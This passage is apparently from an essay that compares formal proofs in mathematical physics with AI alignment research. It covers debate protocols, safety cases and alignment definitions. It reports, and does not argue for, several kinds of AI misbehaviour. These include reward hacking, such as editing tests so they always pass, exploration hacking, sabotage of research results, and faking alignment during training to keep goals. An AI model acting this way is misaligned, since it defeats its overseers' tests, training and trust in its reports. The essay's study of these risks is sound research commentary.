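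This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the error soon comes to light. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone had restricted n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat knew, and the file might still be called "Fermat's Last Theorem". In practice, of the roughly 290 mathematical results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in early October, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebraic question from 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

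Formal statements can also be hard to read. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence for a classification, because a wrong or missing group would make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence for an existence theorem, such as the existence of Yang–Mills theory, because omitting a condition the object must satisfy makes the theorem easier to prove, and Lean gives no warning.

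### The committee's review

OpenAI gave its material to Gross, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the 1973 discovery. He formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They were well placed to judge what should count as Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe had built the first interacting models of the axioms and written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. Douglas had followed progress on the problem for twenty years.

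In their second statement on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They published a positive assessment on 10 November, having also tested the code and its dependencies with help from OpenAI's model Astra. Antipov reports that they accepted the result as mathematically sound but admitted that they did not yet fully understand how the proof works.

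In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty with a problem like this is determining whether the theorem proved is the one announced. They found OpenAI's first formal theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Free fields satisfy Wightman's axioms, so it has been known for decades that some theory does. A proof about Yang–Mills theory must also connect the theory it constructs to the equations of Yang and Mills. The official description of the prize problem requires, for example, that the fields behave at short distances as the calculations of 1973 predict. Choosing such a condition takes knowledge of physics, and two experts might choose differently. Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables had the same problem, since the mathematics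 was correct but people misjudged what it excluded.

The same submission passed the stronger tests, so the weakness was in the first description of the result, not in the construction. The blogger behind *4 gravitons* had expected more trouble, thinking that in a field with so many rival sets of assumptions, a solution would have to win over people who disagree about what a solution is. The committee's verdict is a strong start, but it comes from five people who do not yet fully understand the proof.

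They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Besides being fair, citing known methods would let specialists see which parts of the very long proof are new.

Many mathematicians had objected that the committee kept the proof secret while checking it. Douglas and colleagues replied that a short delay is useful because readers then receive the proof with an account of what it establishes. But they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set it, and proposed that a professional society organize an open discussion. Until then, they will not delay releases. The same day, they published everything else OpenAI had given them, marked as unassessed.

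The Clay Mathematics Institute has been even more cautious. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, dated 4 December 2026, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes proof but does not mention Yang–Mills theory. The institute writes that its rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". By this standard, a formal proof of the mass gap could not win the prize until people understood it.

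### Quarks and the Standard Model

*Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, where Gross works, describes the existence of Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of a larger result. OpenAI also announced a proof that *quantum chromodynamics* exists. This is the Yang–Mills theory of the strong force with quarks included, and it describes what protons are made of. A further result concerns "completions" of the *Standard Model*, the theory of all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. According to DoNews, the completion is a *grand unified theory*, in which the three forces are parts of a single force at extremely short distances. That would be a sensible way around the problem of φ⁴, because even if electromagnetism and the Higgs field cannot exist on their own without a smallest distance, they may still exist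 as the long-distance behaviour of a larger theory whose interactions all fade at short distances. Experiments have found no sign of such a unification, so a proof that one such theory exists would not show that it describes nature. The committee had not assessed either result when it released the material.

In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes separate work on defining the Standard Model on a grid. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which is hard to reproduce on a grid. The natural way to write a rate of change on a grid with spacing a is (ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a))/2a. For a wave e^(ikx), this gives i sin(ka)/a instead of ik. The sine is zero at k = 0, as it should be, but also at k = π/a, where its slope has the opposite sign. Each left-handed particle therefore acquires an unwanted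 right-handed partner.

Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to keep only the left-handed one. For each configuration of the force fields, their method leaves undetermined a *phase*, a complex number of size 1, and one has to choose all these phases consistently. How to do so for the full Standard Model remained an open problem for more than 25 years, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case, and Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. Craig calls the result a candidate definition. It is a starting point like the one Wilson gave for Yang–Mills theory in 1974. Letting the lattice spacing shrink to zero is a further problem, which may have no solution if the Higgs field behaves as φ⁴ does.

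### Gravity

Even a complete Standard Model would not include gravity, or the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. Einstein's equations follow from the action that Hilbert used in 1915, so one can try to treat them like any other field theory. The effective strength of gravity at a distance ℓ is about (ℓ_P/ℓ)², where the *Planck length* ℓ_P is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. This strength is negligible in every particle experiment but grows without limit at shorter distances. The usual form of renormalization then fails, because removing the infinities requires infinitely many new constants that only experiments could determine.

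Wightman's axioms also do not fit quantum gravity. They assume a fixed spacetime, and the fifth applies only if one knows whether light can pass between two regions. In Einstein's theory this depends on how matter bends spacetime, and in a quantum theory of gravity it would itself be uncertain. New axioms would need another way to state that distant events do not influence each other.

String theory avoids the infinities, as far as anyone has calculated, but it too began as a series without the integral that should define it. In 1997, Juan Maldacena proposed a full definition for universes with a particular kind of negative curvature, which ours does not seem to have. In the best-understood case, the definition is a four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory with added matter, which would need its own existence proof.

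## How researchers divide the goal of aligning AI

Like the mathematicians working on Hilbert's problem, AI alignment researchers have not agreed on what would count as finishing, but they have made progress on parts of the goal. Some have listed separate problems. Others have expressed one aspect of the goal as a mathematical problem and solved it. A more recent approach is to write out a complete argument that a system is safe and mark the steps nobody can yet support.

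### What would count as a solution

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that people often talk about solving the alignment problem, and asked in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* what it would be to do so. His revised answer, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), concerns *superintelligent* AI, by which he means AI that is far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. Someone has solved the problem if four conditions hold:

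- Safety: AI systems have not taken control of the world by seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended.
- Benefits: some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as faster progress in medicine.
- Creation: someone has built superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: people can safely get these agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

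Carlsmith distinguishes this from *avoiding* the problem by not building such agents, and from *handling* it by building them but using them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or under very tight restrictions. Either could still be a good outcome if people got the benefits another way.

Carlsmith also describes stricter standards that he does not adopt. One could require methods that stay safe for the most powerful AI physically possible, or that let a careful developer keep up with a reckless one. One could also require safety forever, or at least for the first few decades, or require AI systems that fully share the values people would hold after unlimited reflection. Under his own definition, a company could solve the alignment problem even if a rogue AI built by someone else was already about to take over.

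Other definitions differ on the more basic question of whether alignment concerns an AI system's goals. Under one definition, alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Carlsmith deliberately leaves the systems' motives open and asks only whether people can use their abilities safely, so a system that behaves well partly because it has no opportunity to misbehave could count as a success.

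The history of Hilbert's problem suggests three questions about any part of such a goal. Did people agree on the statement of the subproblem before someone solved it? Does its conclusion establish what the next step assumes? Lanford's theorem, for example, was correct but covered too short a time to lead to the equations of fluids. Who checks that the result is the one announced? OpenAI's first formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory turned out to be too weak.

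### Five problems from 2016

The best-known list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published in 2016. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
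- *Scalable oversight*: the owner cannot check every object the robot throws away, but the robot still has to learn to keep a lost phone.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot tries out new ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: the robot learned its job in an office and now has to work in a factory.

Ten years later, researchers still work on all of these in some form, but several of the problems have changed, most clearly scalable oversight. In 2016 the difficulty was mainly that human attention is limited. An owner with enough time could check every object the robot threw away. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 list with the question, but describes it as how to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than the person judging them. More time may not help if that person cannot understand the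 work.

Reward hacking has moved from toy examples into ordinary products. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems trained to write software often edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some systems trained this way later behaved dishonestly in situations unrelated to coding. The concern about exploration in 2016 was that the robot might try too much. Researchers now also worry about nearly the opposite problem, *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy to keep training from reinforcing it.

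The list helped people start work because each problem came with examples and suggested experiments. But it did not define what would count as solving any of the five, and it included no argument that solving all of them would make a system safe. Kolmogorov's axioms settled the mathematics of probability and left open how to apply it. None of the five problems has reached even that stage. Nobody can check a solution either, since researchers choose their own tests and a good result on one test does not show that the general problem is solved.

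In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote out an argument for the safety of a hypothetical AI system and grouped the argument's weak points into five research areas. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which based the alignment section of its research agenda on the list. The areas are better rules for debates between AI systems, experiments on whether such debates work in practice, exploration hacking, settings in which a single error can do great harm, and how far honest answers lead to good actions.

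Reward hacking is a problem whatever the training method, but better rules for debate matter only if debate is part of the plan. However, each item on the newer list fills a particular gap in the argument, so it is clear what a solution would be good for.

### Logical uncertainty

Some researchers looked for parts of the problem that they could state and solve as mathematics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley wanted a theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. One gap in that theory was *logical uncertainty*, the problem of what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or refuted.

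Standard probability theory gives no useful answer. A statement that follows from the axioms of arithmetic is true in every possible case, so its probability must be 1, even if the shortest proof would take a billion years to find. Yet it seems sensible to give a probability of 1/10 to some very distant digit of π being a 7 until someone calculates it.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a criterion in *Logical Induction* (2016) that resembles the betting games of Ville, Shafer and Vovk, except that the bets are about mathematics. Each day a *deductive process* publishes more proved statements. A *market* sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement, and a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities. A *trader* is a program that decides each day, within reasonable computing time, how many shares to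 buy or sell at the current prices.

On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under each way of assigning truth and falsehood that respects basic logic and agrees with what has appeared so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the market always prices some unproved statement at 0.5 and its negation at 0.4. A trader can buy one share of each every day for 0.9. Exactly one of the two is true, so each pair is worth 1, and the trader gains 0.1 a day without taking any risk or knowing which one is true. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep such prices forever, and in the long run the two must add up to 1.

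The digits of π show how the criterion produces sensible probabilities. Suppose the market prices the statement "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7" on day n, and no fast program can find a pattern in these digits. If the price stayed at 0.3, a trader could sell shares for 0.3 each and pay out 1 on about one in ten, gaining 0.2 per share on average. (The trader has to wait for earlier digits to appear before selling many more shares, because unsettled bets count at their worst possible value.) Only prices that tend to 0.1 prevent both sellers and buyers from profiting this way.

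Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and gave a program that computes one. The number of shares a trader buys or sells must change gradually with the price. So with a single trader and a single statement, if the trader would buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, it does neither at some price in between, and the market sets that price. If the trader would buy even at 1, the market sets the price at 1, where a buyer cannot gain anything. The program combines more and more traders, each with a limited budget, into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader cannot profit.

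The exact criterion appeared together with its solution, so nobody had agreed on it beforehand. However, the paper starts from a list of properties that a good reasoner should have, and proves that formal versions of most of them follow from the criterion. For instance, the prices become well calibrated, and the reasoner learns to predict its own future beliefs. The criterion implies many properties that people wanted for separate reasons, which is good evidence that it is the right one. The result is also straightforward to check, because it is a theorem with a written proof.

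The result was much less useful for aligning real systems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls it a "partial solution". The program is far too slow to use, and the criterion concerns only the long run. If the first million days of a logical inductor's prices were replaced with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any particular belief on any given day. It also concerns beliefs, not goals, so a logical inductor could be as useful to a dangerous agent as to a safe one. Current AI systems are large neural networks, and nobody has shown that these networks satisfy the criterion or anything close to it.

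### An argument with marked gaps

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people are. They consider in detail the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

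The company trains the agent by *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI system answers a question and another attacks the answer. They break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until a human judge can decide the last one. If a program is too long to read, for example, the judge may have to check only which version of a library it uses. The judge's decision determines the reward for both systems. Debate is meant to solve the problem of scalable oversight by making it easier to win with the truth than with a lie.

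The argument has four main claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | A proof that efficient debaters of this kind exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | No known method rules out exploration hacking |
| Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Arguments with hidden flaws, sensitivity to small errors, and systematic human mistakes |
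| The share of errors stays below a limit ε while the system is in use | The company goes on training the system throughout | This works only where a few errors do little harm |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Very subtle sabotage, and cooperation between separate runs |

Suppose that the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and at most one in 1,000 is bad, an average of at most 10 bad actions per run. If successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, that average still allows it in one run out of five, provided the agent behaves perfectly in the other four. The argument that the system is safe therefore also depends on continued training to catch a burst of bad actions early, and on the agent's inability to coordinate its behaviour across runs. Buhl and colleagues state the second condition explicitly.

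They do not think anyone could make a strong case for safety with current techniques. They leave a box in their diagram blank when they have no evidence for that step. Even a complete argument of this kind would not solve the alignment problem as Carlsmith defines it, because the system is not superintelligent and works under heavy restrictions. The system might still produce useful alignment research, one of the early benefits he cares about most.

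### The flaw that neither side can find

The second claim in the table faced a known obstacle, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know the argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no known way to find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains it. One of these ten claims is false. Bob has to pick one to attack, but he can only guess, so his chance of being right is one in ten. After two more rounds of division, the chance that he has picked the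 false claim every time is about one in a thousand.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob estimates the probability of each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives each range a 1/10 probability of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so if she picks a range and says that 1/10 is too high, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her average gain is zero, so her trick no longer works.

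The new rules also make the protocol harder for an honest Alice. If her argument depends on 100 claims that must all be true, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 99 per cent probability of being true. He then rejects a correct argument even though each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by pointing to any of them. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. An argument from 100 claims that must all be true has ρ = 100. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works and the conclusion needs only a majority, then ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

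The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of rounds. If Alice can answer all the claims correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob is allowed more computation. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, honesty earns Alice at least 1/256 on average, but if she is right only half of the time, a suitable Bob holds her to little more than 1/512. The second half does not require stability. If Alice knows no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

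To prove the second half, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build Bob out of Alice. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. As long as Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, he shifts them in the direction she would point to. Only a limited number of these corrections are possible, so Bob does not need to be enormously larger than Alice when each round has few claims. The bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round, and this factor is about a billion for ten claims.

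### What the theorem leaves to the other claims

This comes close to what the second claim in the safety case requires. Under a corollary, Alice gives the right answer with probability above 1 − 5ε when the two debaters are near equilibrium. But the conditions are demanding. For 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and three rounds, Alice must be able to answer all the claims, and the argument must be stable, on all but about one in 25,600 questions. Training must also bring the debaters to within about 0.00004 of their best possible rewards. Nobody knows whether real research questions come close to meeting these conditions.

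The theorem also gives no way to find Bob. Each correction in the proof uses the true answers, and if anyone had those, the debate would be unnecessary. Whether ordinary training would find such a Bob is part of the first claim, which is still open. The proof also assumes that the human judge is right about the small questions at the end.

This part of the chain has already needed a correction. The July 2026 version reports that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. The old definition limited errors in the probability of a claim given the answers to other claims, while the new one limits errors in the probability of each claim taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the authors. The usual process of mathematical criticism worked, but it took about a year, and in the meantime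 a reader of the safety case could have believed that one of its steps was already proved.

### Later work on debate

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones and gives an answer to each. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that one.

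Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it. Bob then has at least a 17/66 chance, or about a quarter, of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules do not let her rely on such an argument.

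For other ways of combining claims, Bob weights the claims so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total of all the weights that meets this condition is ρ. If he picks claims in proportion to these weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ in each round, and at least 1/ρᵈ in all d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64, so about 300 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99 per cent probability. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or nearly a million, final claims.

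This protocol needs weaker assumptions about training. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written in the paper on prover-estimator debate that they believed an average guarantee was the best one could hope for.) Li and colleagues also proved that any method that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. Better rules will therefore not extend debate to arguments in which every step matters unless researchers also learn more about how people judge.

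*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit with s components can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, which is 33 bits for a billion components. The result helps with the original worry of 2016, the amount of human attention needed, but doesn't address how hard it is to argue well.

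*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) is less encouraging. Lechner and colleagues point out that earlier theory studied debaters who already know how the judge decides, whereas in practice debaters have to learn this from the judge's decisions. They found cases in which two debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while two who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found that for any number m above 1, there are problems that a learner can master with m mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to m × k if the judge errs k times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to little more than k mistakes in the long run.

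These are worst cases, where the errors can be as harmful as possible. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. The new result is compatible with that view, but it shows that they need to assume more about human judges than a low error rate, since a few errors in the wrong places can teach the debaters many wrong answers.

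Experiments so far are inconclusive. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. The benefit has not carried over to settings where debaters and judges have the same information, which are closer to that of an AI system that is simply more capable than its judge.

### Who checks a safety case

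Mathematicians can check the theorems about debate, but no one can check the rest of the chain that way because it concerns people, computers and company procedures. Someone has to decide whether real arguments are stable enough, whether the judges are good enough, and whether the list of possible dangers is complete. The company that wants to use the system would normally write the safety case, so someone else has to check it.

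*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes current work on this point by comparing it with older safety-critical industries, where a safety case accompanies a system throughout its life and influences its design. Alignment researchers have mostly written arguments to justify systems that were already built. This is a fair criticism of the field, though it applies less to the debate sketch, which prescribes how the company should train, isolate and monitor its agent. The sketch suggests that regular outside checks could confirm that the company follows its own rules, but it does not specify who would have the authority to reject the finished argument.

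### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most of the field is working on the wrong parts of the problem. In December 2024 he published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, which begins with the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth argues that alignment researchers likewise choose problems because they are easy, rather than because humanity's survival depends on solving them.

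Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob works on debate, produces small but visible results, and receives more funding, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. After some years the field consists mostly of people like Bob. Wentworth adds that people also avoid a hard problem when they see no way to begin, and afterwards find reasons why an easier one is worth doing. He proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physicist with a doctorate, and letting them form their own community.

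Wentworth concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones, so this part of the argument cannot show that the work is useless. He assumes that it is and refers readers to other essays for the reasons. In a review on the same page as *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critic replied that much of what he calls looking under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. Another reader objected that Wentworth attributes disagreement to his opponents' supposed mental failings. Other commenters pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so someone who insists on working only on those parts may spend years on the wrong problem. A more favourable reviewer found the description of the field insightful but questioned its premise, suggesting that researchers may do better by following their curiosity towards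 a deep understanding of AI than by trying to solve one given problem.

The history of debate supports both sides. Researchers published the obfuscated arguments problem as a serious objection to their own method and worked on it for years until they had a partial answer. But they got past it by assuming that arguments are stable and judges are reliable. Adding an assumption that makes the problem easier is one of the habits Wentworth describes. Whether this was progress depends on whether the assumptions hold for the questions that matter, and there is still very little evidence on that. Hilbert would have approved of starting with a simpler problem, but only if its methods could later be generalized.

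### Where the comparison with physics fails

Physics did not depend on Hilbert's programme. Engineers used the Boltzmann equation and the equations of fluids for a century before anyone derived them from colliding particles, because experiments had shown that they worked. AI developers can also learn from tests, and where errors do little harm, they can correct a system after it goes wrong. But if an experiment ends in a loss of control, they cannot repeat it with better precautions. In such cases, the argument that the system is safe has to be good enough before anyone uses the system, and a gap in that argument matters more than a gap in the theory of gases did.

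The mathematicians also had no deadline. Fifty years passed between Lanford's theorem and the derivation of the fluid equations, and the delay did no harm. Carlsmith thinks that people may build superintelligent agents quite soon, whether or not anyone is ready. If so, a subproblem whose solution is useful only after several others are solved is worth much less than it would be in mathematics. Carlsmith hopes, as do Buhl and colleagues, that AI systems that are already safe enough will help with the remaining work. This could save a lot of time, but people would have to judge alignment research that they could not have done themselves, which is again the problem of scalable oversight.

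Finally, gases behave today as they did in 1900, so each generation of mathematicians could build on the theorems of the last. AI systems change from year to year, and a result about one kind of system may not apply to its successor. They may also react to being studied. A model can behave well during training to keep goals that its developers would otherwise remove, or avoid exploring some strategies to keep the developers from discovering them.

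This weakens a type of argument that the theory of gases relies on. Lanford could ignore the initial states for which the Boltzmann equation fails because they are extremely improbable and a gas has no tendency to move towards them. But training rewards a debater for every argument that persuades the judge, including false ones. If people reliably misjudge a few questions, a capable debater may learn to steer towards those questions, however rare they are.
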